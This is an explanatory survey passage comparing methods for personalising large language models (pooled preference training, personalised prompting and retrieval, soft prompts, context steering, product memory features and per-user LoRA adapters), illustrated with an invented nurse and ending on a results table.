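# Personalising large language models: preference learning, personalised prompting and personalised adaptation compared

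## What does it mean to personalise a language model, and where can it be done?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developers set by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a very large body of writing. When someone uses the finished model, the parameters stay fixed and only the input changes. The input, or prompt, contains the user's request and anything else the operator adds, such as standing instructions or the earlier conversation. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, called fine-tuning, does change the parameters.

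Personalising a language model means making its answers depend on who is asking. Without personalisation, two people who send the same input to the same model get the same answer, apart from some randomness. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines personalisation as tailoring a system's output to the preferences, needs and characteristics of a person or a group, and adds that not all fine-tuning counts. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical textbooks gets a better medical model, but not a personalised one, because every nurse gets the same model.

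### What ordinary training does with many people's judgements

Most models that people use have already had training on human taste, just not on any one person's. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to a broad range of written requests. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

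1. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, written by the contractors.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much a contractor would like it.
3. The team trained the language model again so that its answers would earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step one.

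The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, with no information about who judged the answer. Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. In about a quarter of comparisons, then, they preferred different answers, but the reward model can give each answer only one score. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness and some is taste. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

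When the same team split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time, the models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. A good deal of taste therefore carries over from one group to another, which gives some support to pooling their preferences. But the contractors had all worked from the same written instructions and passed the same screening test, which makes them more uniform than the public.

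What happens to the disagreements? Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the target of ordinary training as an average over users:

π_s(y | c) = E_u[π_p(y | u, c)]

Here c is the context, y an answer, π_p the preferences of one user u, and π_s the pooled preference that the model learns, which is an average over users. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a single score has to represent everybody, training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule under which an option earns a point from each voter for every rival it beats.

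A reward model trained on pooled preferences can favour an answer that most people don't like best. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 60 prefer a one-line answer, then a short answer with one reason, then a long essay. The other 40 prefer the short answer with a reason, then the essay, then the one-line answer. With two points for each first choice and one for each second, the short answer with a reason scores 140, the one-line answer 120 and the essay 40. If every pair of answers comes up equally often in training, the reward model will rank the short answer with a reason highest, although 60 people prefer the one-line answer to both alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of majority dissatisfaction among the expected failures of pooled training, along with the erasure of rare preferences and the chance for labellers to manipulate the result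 by misreporting their preferences.

When labellers are split between two options, a model trained on their pooled preferences follows the majority. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives the example of 60% of labellers wanting directness and 40% wanting caveats, where the trained model will be direct with everyone. She objects that pooling serves an "average user" who may not exist.

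In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) measured how far individual users' preferences differ from the average, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, then compared each ranking with the one from everybody's votes together. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the mean correlation was 0.43 when they computed the rankings with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and 0.04 when they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice.

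The second correlation, 0.04, probably exaggerates how much individual users differ from the pooled ranking. The study covers 20 models, which make 190 possible pairings, and these users sent an average of 59 different queries each. A personal ranking built on so few votes contains a lot of chance variation, which pulls its correlation with any other ranking towards zero. The researchers interpret the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model picks up individual variation better, but sparse data would explain it at least as well. Testing how well half of a user's votes predicts the other half would help distinguish the two explanations. Users do differ from the pooled ranking, but it is hard to say from these results by how much.

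Personalisation needs no new kind of data, only a record of which user made each judgement. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) distinguishes personal methods, which learn from judgements linked to individual users, from general methods, which pool everyone's judgements.

### The definition, and the data it runs on

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, define a personalised model by what it conditions on:

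y = argmax_y P(y | q, C_u)

A personalised language model should return the answer y that is most probable given a query q and the data C_u that the system holds about user u. Without C_u, this describes an ordinary language model.

An invented user will help from here on. Maya is a nurse who uses an assistant at work. Liu and colleagues sort user data into four kinds, and she has some of each:

- **Profile and relationships.** Her job, her ward, the colleagues she works with.
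- **Past dialogues.** The questions she has put to the assistant, with its answers.
- **Past content.** Things she has written, above all her notes on patients, but also reviews and comments.
- **Past interactions.** What she has clicked, rated or chosen.

The last kind mixes different sorts of judgement. The survey's example is a list of film ratings, which judge films rather than anything the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate category for pairwise preferences, where a user picks one of several candidate answers. That seems better, because the user's choice is direct evidence of how the model should answer, while using a film rating requires guessing what the user's taste in films reveals about the answers they want.

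Maya's notes are short and blunt, but when the assistant offers her two answers to a question, she picks the longer one, which gives reasons. These preferences are consistent because she writes her notes for colleagues who know the patient, but may have to check the assistant's answers before acting on them.

The definition leaves open what makes an answer "most probable" for Maya. With the same query and user data, the best answer is curt if P is the probability that she would write y, but long and supported by reasons if P is the probability that she would choose y.

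In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress the difference between replicating a user's behaviour and catering to the user's preferences, and they criticise earlier surveys, including that of Zhang and colleagues, for conflating the two. They base their own formal definition on preference. They posit a reward r(x, y, u), which measures how well answer y to input x satisfies user u, and look for the model that earns the highest expected reward from each user. Unlike the reward in the pooled version, this one depends on the user.

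The difference does not always matter. Xie and colleagues point to recommender systems and review prediction, where what people do tracks what they like so closely that better imitation also means better service. Maya also wants imitation if she asks the assistant to draft a note that will go out under her name. The difference matters when the user reads one kind of text and writes another, which must happen quite often when people ask an assistant questions.

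### Three places to make the change

Liu and colleagues divide the methods into three levels.

Personalised prompting works at the input level. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the system adds information about the user to the request. This is written as y = f(q ⊕ φ(C_u)), where y is the output, f is the model, q is the query and C_u is the user data. The function φ extracts the relevant part of that data, using a summariser, a search through stored records or an encoder that turns the data into vectors, and ⊕ combines the extract with the query. For Maya, prompting would put her job and a few of her relevant notes before each question she asks.

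Personalised adaptation works at the model level. It trains a small number of parameters on user data, usually in a LoRA adapter added to a frozen model. For Maya, it would train these parameters on all her notes so that the model produces text like them.

The objective level concerns what counts as a good answer. Liu and colleagues call personalisation at this level personalised alignment, though preference learning is a plainer name. It would fit the model to a record of which answers Maya picked over others.

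On the survey's project page, Liu and colleagues use the scheme to recommend prompting when the job is mainly to recall explicit facts or add light context, adaptation when the model has to absorb an implicit style or habit, and alignment when the problem is subjective preference or a trade-off between values. This is a sensible first guess for Maya, because her ward is a fact, her bluntness is a style, and her liking for reasons is a preference. But it is only a rule of thumb, and people can apply it only if they already know which of the three problems they have.

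### Other surveys cut the field differently

Researchers do not agree on this three-way division. Guan and colleagues call the whole field personalised alignment, and treat prompting and parameter changes as two ways to achieve it. They add two others, which are encoding the user as vectors inside the model and using agents, which organise several steps or tools into a workflow that suits the user. Xie and colleagues divide methods mainly by whether they act during training or while the model is answering, and reserve user modelling for cases where there is no feedback to learn from.

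More recent papers list different techniques. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, name prompting, retrieval and personalised alignment. They treat retrieval, the search through stored records, as a separate family, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as a kind of prompting. Their list has no family for the adapter that imitates a person's writing. They decline to name a "best" technique because the choice depends on the available data, the computing budget and how much personalisation the task needs. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) groups prompting and retrieval together again and makes agentic memory the third family. Agentic memory is a store that the system keeps adding to and updating as it deals with the user. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) divides the field by four capabilities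 of an agent, one of which is memory, instead of assigning personalisation to a single place.

The surveys disagree about where individual methods belong. Liu and colleagues classify OPPU, which gives every user a LoRA adapter, as adaptation, while Xie and colleagues list per-user adapters of this sort under alignment at training time. Context steering compares the model's output probabilities with and without a short user profile and amplifies the difference. Liu and colleagues treat it as a special case of prompting, whereas Guan and colleagues group it with methods in which a reward guides the choice of each token.

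The boxes overlap because they answer two different questions. One is where the change is made. The other is what the change is fitted to. Laid out for Maya, the combinations look like this:

| Where the change is made | Fitted to what Maya writes and does | Fitted to which answers Maya prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Put her profile or relevant notes in front of the question | Put her past choices between answers in front of the question |
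| Parameters | Train an adapter to reproduce her notes | Train the model towards a reward learned from her choices |
| Choice of each token | Amplify the influence of her profile | Add a weighted reward score to the model's own probabilities |

Prompting is the top row, preference learning is the right-hand column, and adaptation, in the sense of training on what a user produces, is a single cell. One step can't be both prompting and adaptation, since the parameters either change or stay fixed, but it can be both prompting and preference learning, as in the top right-hand cell.

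Some methods put a user's feedback into the model's input. PPT has the model write two answers to each request, asks the user to rank them and adds the ranking to the input for next time. Liu and colleagues classify it as alignment, although it never changes the model's parameters. MemPrompt keeps a memory of the model's mistakes and the user's feedback on them, and uses it to improve later prompts. They classify this method as prompting. Preference learning is therefore not the only approach that uses feedback data, although it is the only one that makes satisfying the user's judgement the training objective.

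A builder can combine methods from more than one cell. Gârbacea regards prompting and training as complementary and expects hybrids to do best, with prompts supplying the immediate context and trained parameters storing stable long-term preferences. An assistant for Maya could look up today's ward notes, use an adapter when it drafts a note in her name, and use a reward learned from her choices when she asks it a question.

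## How does personalised prompting work?

The general form of personalised prompting is y = f(q ⊕ φ(C_u)). Most of the design work goes into φ, which has to turn everything the system holds about a user (C_u) into something small enough to send with the question (q).

The simplest φ leaves the history unchanged, and the system pastes all of it into the prompt. This works for a short history, but many histories are long. In LaMP, a benchmark used in much of this research, the average history ranges from about 16 tweets in one task to over 180 product reviews in another, according to *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026). In *PERSOMA* (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024), writing out the titles, descriptions and ratings of 50 films took about 16,000 tokens, which was more than the model could accept. Many newer models would accept that many, but the operator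 pays to process them for every query. *PERSOMA* also cites earlier findings that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, and that irrelevant text makes their answers worse.

### A written summary

One way to shrink the history is to have a language model read it and write a short profile in plain words. The system stores the profile and puts it in front of every question. Maya's might read:

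> Nurse on a surgical ward. Writes short, blunt notes. Likes answers that give reasons.

The summarising happens in advance, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023), which is aimed at voice assistants, reports that searching the history with a neural retriever added 10 to 30 seconds per request. To avoid this delay, its method combines summaries written beforehand with a faster search. Developers can also train the summariser. Matryoshka, a method surveyed by Liu and colleagues, fine-tunes the model that writes the summary but not the model that answers.

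The summariser has to select what to keep before the user asks a question, so it can leave out details needed for the answer. If Maya wrote on Tuesday that one patient had started a new drug, a sensible three-line profile of her would leave that out, but it may be the only part of her user data that matters for a question she asks on Thursday.

### Retrieval, with five of Maya's notes

Retrieval keeps every record whole and selects which ones to use only when a request arrives. The system scores each record for similarity to the request and adds the k highest-scoring records to the prompt.

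Two scoring methods are common. BM25 counts the words that the record and the request share, giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever such as Contriever turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and then compares the vectors.

Suppose Maya types: "Write a handover note. Mr Hale fell by his bed at 6 a.m., no injury seen." Her store holds five notes, and a dense retriever gives them these (invented) scores:

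| Stored note | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|
| Mrs Ito. Fell in bathroom 22:40. No injury. Doctor told. | 0.81 |
| Mr Cole. Fell by bed 03:15. Grazed elbow, dressed. | 0.78 |
| Mr Hale. Started apixaban Tuesday. | 0.74 |
| Bed 6 rail loose. Reported. | 0.52 |
| Mrs Lund. Home 14:00 with daughter. | 0.31 |

With k = 2, the system takes the first two and assembles this prompt:

> Here are two notes this nurse has written.
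> Mrs Ito. Fell in bathroom 22:40. No injury. Doctor told.
> Mr Cole. Fell by bed 03:15. Grazed elbow, dressed.
> In the same style, write the note she asks for: Mr Hale fell by his bed at 6 a.m., no injury seen.

The draft will probably look just like one of Maya's. It might copy "Doctor told" from the first note, even if no one has told a doctor. But it can't mention the apixaban, because the note about it ranked third. Apixaban is a blood thinner, so a fall that left no visible mark could still cause serious bleeding, and the next shift needs to know about the drug.

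Once the prompt contains one note about a fall, the second chosen note adds little, but the retriever scored each note separately and couldn't account for the overlap. Setting k to 3 would fix this request. For another request, the important note could rank seventh, and a k large enough to include it would fill most prompts with unneeded text. BM25 might have done better here, because "Hale" is a rare word in a store of several hundred notes and "fell" isn't. Another remedy is to train the retriever, which PEARL and ROPG do, according to Liu and colleagues, based on how much a record improves the generated text and not just how closely it resembles the request.

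### The LaMP benchmark

Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, built the standard test for methods of this kind. They define a user's history as pairs of past inputs and outputs, where the user either produced the output or approved it. The benchmark has seven tasks:

| Task | Input | History | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | A paper by the user, and two others of which the user cited one | The user's papers (title and abstract) | Accuracy |
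| Film tagging | A film description and 15 possible tags | Films the user has tagged | Accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | The text of a review | Past reviews with their star ratings | MAE, RMSE |
| News headline | An article | The journalist's past articles and headlines | ROUGE |
| Scholarly title | An abstract | The researcher's past abstracts and titles | ROUGE |
| Email subject | An email | Past emails and subject lines | ROUGE |
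| Tweet paraphrase | A tweet to reword | The user's past tweets | ROUGE |

MAE is the average error in stars, and RMSE is a similar measure that penalises large errors more heavily. F1 combines the proportion of predicted labels that are right with the proportion of right labels that the model predicts. ROUGE compares a generated text with the one the user wrote. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two have in common, while ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

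All of these scores measure how closely the output matches something the user wrote or chose. No user judges the output, and Salemi and colleagues concede that measures like ROUGE leave the user out of the evaluation. LaMP could therefore show whether a system drafts notes like Maya's, but not whether she is happy with the answers to her questions.

The benchmark has two versions. One tests a model on users who were not in the training data. The other tests it on each user's most recent items and uses the older ones as history.

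Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, FlanT5-base, and varied what went into the prompt. Their results for new users on citation identification, where a random guess would be right half the time, separate several possible sources of improvement.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% |
| One random record from any user | 53.9% |
| One random record from this user | 59.8% |
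| This user's best match by BM25 | 64.9% |
| This user's best match by Contriever | 68.8% |
| Retriever and number of records tuned for the task | 73.4% |

Both the owner of the record and its relevance make a difference. The same holds for FlanT5-XXL, a larger model that the team did not fine-tune. Its score on this task rose from 52.0% to 69.9% when it received the user's records, and its average improvement over all the tasks was 12.2%. Its scores fell slightly only on tweet paraphrasing.

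Retrieving more records does not always improve results. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested different values of k on six LaMP tasks and found the best overall quality at k = 5. Even at that setting, retrieval gave a worse result than using no records 23.2% of the time, which an average improvement conceals. At k = 10, that rate rose to 31.7% and overall quality was slightly lower.

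The same team tested how much of the benefit depended on the records being the user's own. With the user's own records in the prompt, the model's log-probability for the text the user actually wrote rose by 0.041 per token. With other people's records matched for topic and length, it rose by 0.024, and with another user's whole profile, by 0.005. Part of the benefit of retrieval therefore seems to come from having a good example on the right subject, whoever wrote it.

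Their own method, ENOUGH, builds the prompt one record at a time and can stop at any point, including before the first record. A small trained network predicts the value of each possible next step from how much the record would help, how much more it would help than a similar record from a stranger, and how many tokens it would take up. The resulting prompts contain an average of 510 tokens of user data, compared with 931 for plain Contriever retrieval, and score about 8% higher on the combined quality index. Because the prediction accounts for what is already in the prompt, a method like this could skip Maya's second note about a fall and pick the one about apixaban.

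Retrieval also misses patterns that appear only across the whole history. A few of Maya's notes aren't enough to show which words she uses most. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2025), in *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples*, computed such patterns from each author's full history and added them to the retrieved samples as a sentence or two. They also added samples from very different authors for contrast. On tweets, this raised ROUGE-1 from 0.437 to 0.501. Lists of favourite words and grammatical patterns helped, but numbers, such as an average sentiment of 0.29, did little or made the output worse. The added description is another summary of the author's history, but a program calculates it, and it supplements retrieval instead of replacing it.

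Salemi and colleagues point out that most of LaMP's texts are public, so a model may have been trained on them, and that the citation task, choosing between two papers, isn't much like looking for something to cite. The emails are private, so later work such as *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) uses only the other six tasks. The texts to be generated are also very short. A successor, *LaMP-QA*, tests long answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, which is closer to what people ask of an assistant.

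### Soft prompts

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, and all its later steps work on vectors. A soft prompt consists of vectors that go directly into the model and need not correspond to any word.

Hebert and colleagues, at Google, built PERSOMA on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. A text encoder turns each item of the user's history (here a film's title, its description and the user's rating) into vectors.
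2. A small trained network converts these into soft-prompt vectors of the kind the language model can use.
3. The system joins them to 20 more learned vectors, which represent the task, and feeds everything to the language model PaLM 2.

In the version that counts as pure prompting, PaLM 2 stays frozen, and training changes only the small network and the task vectors to make the correct output more probable. Training uses the combined histories of 114,000 people. A new user needs no separate training run because the trained network can already convert her history.

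The test was to predict which of 19 film genres a user likes and dislikes. Given a user's last 10 films, the frozen version of PERSOMA reached an F1 of 0.323, compared with 0.335 for a PaLM 2 fine-tuned to read the same films as text. With 50 films, the text no longer fitted in PaLM 2's input, while PERSOMA needed only 130 input positions and reached 0.541. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much more capable model, read the 50 films as text and scored 0.261. However, PERSOMA was trained on this task and Gemini was not, so the gap doesn't show that vectors carry more information than text. The comparison with the fine-tuned PaLM 2 is fairer, and the written prompt scored slightly higher in it.

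When the network compressed the history of 50 films further, into 20 vectors, the input shrank from 130 positions to 100 and F1 dropped from 0.541 to 0.339.

Soft prompts also require access to the model's internals. A developer has to pass error signals back through the language model to train the small network, and insert vectors where tokens would normally go to use it. Someone who can only send the model text can do neither. Maya also can't read the vectors to check whether they misrepresent her, whereas she could correct a written profile in a few seconds.

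### Contrastive steering

A profile in the prompt may affect the answer too little or too much, and rewording it is a clumsy way to adjust that. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, offer a numerical control. For each new token, the system runs the model twice, with the profile C and without it, on the same prompt P. Each run gives every candidate token x a raw score, called a logit. The difference between the two scores is the influence of the profile on that token:

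F(x) = LLM(x | C, P) − LLM(x | ∅, P)

The system then adds a multiple of this influence to the ordinary score:

CoS_λ(x) = LLM(x | C, P) + λ · F(x)

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary prompting with a profile, λ = −1 removes the profile's influence, and positive values strengthen that influence beyond ordinary prompting.

Suppose Maya, whose profile lists her as a nurse, asks how apixaban works. The answer so far is "Apixaban works by", and the next token can be only "inhibiting", which leads to an explanation of clotting factors, or "thinning", which leads to "the blood".

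| | "inhibiting" | "thinning" |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the profile | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Score with the profile | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Influence F | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Steered score at λ = 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The probability of "inhibiting" is 27% without the profile and 62% with it. This probability rises to e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%, at λ = 1 and to 97% at λ = 2.

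He and colleagues asked 15 people to rate how well film descriptions suited a stated taste in genres. The ratings rose with λ, with a correlation of 0.67, but participants were judging how personalised the descriptions were, not how useful. One prompt combined a liking for comedy with a question about *Blade Runner 2049*. At a high λ, the model's answer emphasised wordplay and comic relief in a film it also described as dark and serious. The researchers count this as a success, but a comedy fan who chose the film because of that answer might be disappointed.

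The method needs no training, but it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary answer and works only if the model's operator gives access to token probabilities. On a test of factual questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. Numerical problems appeared from about λ = 4. He and colleagues doubt that the method works well with long inputs, where a short profile at the start may have little influence to amplify.

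### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The large commercial assistants rely on written summaries and retrieval. Their makers' documentation mostly describes memory as information that the system looks up or adds to a conversation.

OpenAI is the most explicit about how it personalises prompts. Since 2024 ChatGPT has kept a list of saved memories, such as a user's dietary preferences. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) explains that a background process now also goes through past conversations and writes an up-to-date picture of the user. One aim is to keep summaries current, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares the result to custom instructions and says that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", which makes this a form of personalised prompting.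 According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every reply, and the summary that users can inspect may leave out details that still affect the answers.

Claude can carry remembered context into new conversations and search old chats when the user asks, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The programmer Simon Willison found that an earlier version ran its searches as visible tool calls, so he could see when Claude was consulting his old chats and what it looked for. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, have shared the same memory since August 2026, and users can read and edit it topic by topic.

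Gemini can also use information from a user's other Google services. In Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, from January 2026, the writer needs his family's licence plate number at a shop counter, and Gemini finds it in a picture in Google Photos. Google's instructions for making Gemini forget something also suggest that it retrieves the information. The user has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app that contains it, because Gemini could still find it in whichever remained. If the information were stored in the model's parameters, these steps would not remove it.

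Companies also train models on user data, but this is separate from personalised prompting. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Google (2026) says it uses information from connected apps both to provide Gemini and to improve it. Both companies present this as improving a product that all users share, so it is not personalised adaptation, which would give Maya her own parameters.

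In OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory, correct recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The two tests may not be equally hard, but one would expect adherence to score lower, because a stored preference must not only reach the prompt, as a fact must, but also change the answer in the right way.

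## How does personalised adaptation work?

Once an operator has trained an adapter on Maya's notes, the prompt needs to contain only her request.

### The training loss

The training is ordinary fine-tuning on one person's data. For each example, with input x and target text y, it minimises the negative log-likelihood of the target:

L = − Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t; Θ, ΔΘ_u)

Here y_t is the t-th token of the target, y_<t are the tokens before it, Θ are the frozen parameters of the base model, and ΔΘ_u are the parameters added for user u. Training changes only ΔΘ_u.

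One of Maya's notes begins "Mr Cole. Fell by bed". Suppose that after "Mr Cole." the base model gives "Fell" a probability of 2%, because most people would write "was found" or "had a fall". The loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. If training raises the probability to 40%, the loss drops to 0.9. The target can also be a label, such as the tag she gave a film or the stars she gave a product, and the loss formula is the same.

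The model therefore learns to reproduce a target. The loss doesn't measure whether Maya would like the output, and it treats a note she wrote badly at the end of a night shift the same as any other. When the target is a star rating, the data does contain her opinion, but the model is trained to predict that opinion rather than to produce output she would like. Developers can also train an adapter on preference pairs, but this uses a different loss and counts as preference learning.

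### LoRA and what it costs

Most of these methods use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a large matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx

If x has 4,096 numbers and the rank is 8, A condenses x to 8 numbers and B expands those 8 into a correction of 4,096 numbers. This restricts the correction to 8 directions, which is why the adapter is so small:

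| | Parameters | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| One 4096 × 4096 matrix | 16.8 million | 33.6 MB |
| A rank-8 adapter for that matrix | 65,536 | 131 KB |
| Adapters for two matrices in each of 32 layers | 4.2 million | 8.4 MB |
| The same for a million users | 4.2 trillion | 8.4 TB |

The third row shows a common set-up for Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. A full copy of the model for each user would take about 14 GB.

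A single hard drive can hold 8.4 TB, so training time is a bigger obstacle than storage. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that one user's adapter for predicting product ratings took about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, training adapters for a million users would take one processor 38 years. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 20 seconds per user, which would still mean nearly eight months for a million users. The operator also has to retrain whenever users have added enough new data to matter.

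### One adapter each, or one for everybody

OPPU (One PEFT Per User) gives each person a private adapter. PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, here means training a few added parameters. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama-2-7B on other users' data to adapt it to the task, then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each test user's history. Where the history consisted only of texts, such as tweets, they trained the adapter to predict each next token.

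On the LaMP benchmark, adding the private adapters raised film-tagging accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0% and cut the average error in product ratings from 0.223 stars to 0.179. Headline generation barely improved, with ROUGE-1 rising from 0.186 to 0.191. One user in the film task often chose the tag "based on a book", and the adapter learned this preference. An adapter trains on the user's whole history, so it can learn patterns that retrieval misses. The test favoured the method, though, because the 100 test users on each task were those with the longest histories. In the product-rating task, they averaged 960 reviews each.

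The alternative is to train one adapter on everybody's data and give each user only a short vector, called a user embedding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized LoRA for Human-Centered Text Understanding*, call their version PLoRA. In slightly simplified notation, with vectors written as rows, a layer computes:

h′ = hW + (hA + pV)B

Here h is the layer's input, W the frozen matrix, and p the user's embedding. All users share A, B and V. A new user's p starts at zero, so they first get the shared model. The system then trains p on a few examples and leaves everything else fixed.

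The user's own contribution, pVB, doesn't depend on h, so at any one layer it adds the same shift whatever the text is about. OPPU's correction, BAx, varies with the input. PLoRA should therefore be better at capturing that someone is a harsh reviewer than that she is harsh about sequels, although later layers can combine the shift with the text in more complicated ways.

Zhang, Wang and their co-authors tested PLoRA on predicting the star rating that went with a review. A constant shift is useful for this task because two people may use the same words and give different ratings. With the model Flan-T5 and IMDB film reviews, accuracy was 52.5% with an ordinary shared adapter and 58.7% with user embeddings. On a separate set of new users, it was 48.1% with no information about them and 58.0% after the system trained their embeddings. They did not test whether an embedding can capture how a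 person writes, which Maya would need for her notes.

### Building an adapter without training it

PER-PCS, the method of *Personalized Pieces*, builds a new user's adapter from parts of other people's. It works in four steps:

1. The operator groups users by the similarity of their histories, picks the most active consenting user from each of 50 groups, and trains a private adapter for each of these sharers.
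2. It splits each adapter into pieces, one per layer, and trains a small "gate" vector for each piece, which describes the inputs that the piece suits.
3. It runs the new user's history through the model. At each layer, it compares the model's internal state with all the gates and takes the pieces that match best.
4. It averages the chosen pieces, giving better matches more weight.

The new user's adapter needs no training, and the operator can store it as a list of piece numbers and weights. Tan and colleagues report that in text classification PER-PCS reached 99.28% of OPPU's performance, with 38 times less storage and 7 times less computation. That percentage overstates how much of the benefit of personalisation PER-PCS keeps, because it compares whole scores, and the model would have achieved most of each score without personalisation. In film tagging with no retrieved records, accuracy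 was 34.0% without an adapter, 41.0% with an assembled one and 46.3% with a private one. The assembled adapter thus gave a little over half of the private adapter's gain on that task, and the two adapters performed equally well on product ratings.

In federated training, each user's device trains on its own data and sends parameters, not texts, to a server, which combines them. Liu and colleagues describe FDLoRA, in which each user has two adapters, one for general knowledge and one for personal knowledge, and shares only the general one. Federated training keeps Maya's notes off the server, but her phone has to do the training.

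Profile-to-PEFT, the method in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, replaces per-user training with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters. A language model summarises the user's history, a retriever adds the records closest to the current request, and an encoder turns both into one vector. The hypernetwork uses this vector to compute the matrices A and B for every layer. Its developers train it on many users at once with the same imitation loss as before, so that the adapter it produces from a user's earlier records makes that user's later outputs more probable.

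With the hypernetwork, producing a user's adapter takes 0.57 seconds instead of 20.44. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so it saves time overall after about 1,450 users. The adapters it produced averaged 58.0% accuracy on the classification tasks, compared with 56.8% for private adapters and 50.5% for the base model. Private adapters were clearly better at predicting product ratings, with an average error of 0.281 stars compared with 0.383.

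It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on having the user's own profile. On a second set of users, chosen to be unlike those in training, classification accuracy was 58.1%. It fell to 53.5%, close to the base model's 53.2%, when Tan and colleagues shuffled the profiles. They take this as evidence that the hypernetwork uses the profile's content. But accuracy was still 57.0% with what they call a random user profile. If that means another user's profile, most of the gain on these tasks came from having a sensible profile, whether or not it was the user's own.

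The method also combines features of prompting and adaptation. It changes the model's parameters, but it never trains on Maya's data and, like a prompting system, must reread her history for each request. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) applies the same idea to models small enough to run on a user's device.

### How much of a private adapter is personal?

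Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, measured how much different users' private adapters have in common. They identified 32 directions, out of 4,096 possible ones, that the adapters of one group of users shared, then measured how much of other users' adapters lay along them. The share was between 54% and 68%, depending on the task, whereas for 32 random directions it would be under 1%.

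They then pooled all users' records, assigned them at random to made-up users and trained adapters for these. The directions these adapters shared still captured between 38% and 54% of the real users' adapters, so at least two-thirds of the overlap appears even when the adapters don't correspond to real people. Each user's adapter seems to use much of its capacity to relearn the same task.

The LINEUP method shares most of its capacity across users, in a bank of 32 small adapters, each of rank 4, trained jointly on many users' data. It uses the user's history to narrow the bank to 4 or 16 candidates, and the current request to weight the 4 that the model will use. The user-specific part is a code of eight numbers, which shifts the model's internal state in one to three middle layers. For a new user, the system estimates this code from the history and refines it in ten training steps.

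The team tested LINEUP on six LaMP tasks with Llama-2-7B, on users who had played no part in training the bank. It had the best average on all 12 measures. These are some of the results:

| | Trained on the task, not personalised | Private adapter (OPPU) | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tagging, accuracy | 47.0% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Product rating, average error in stars | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
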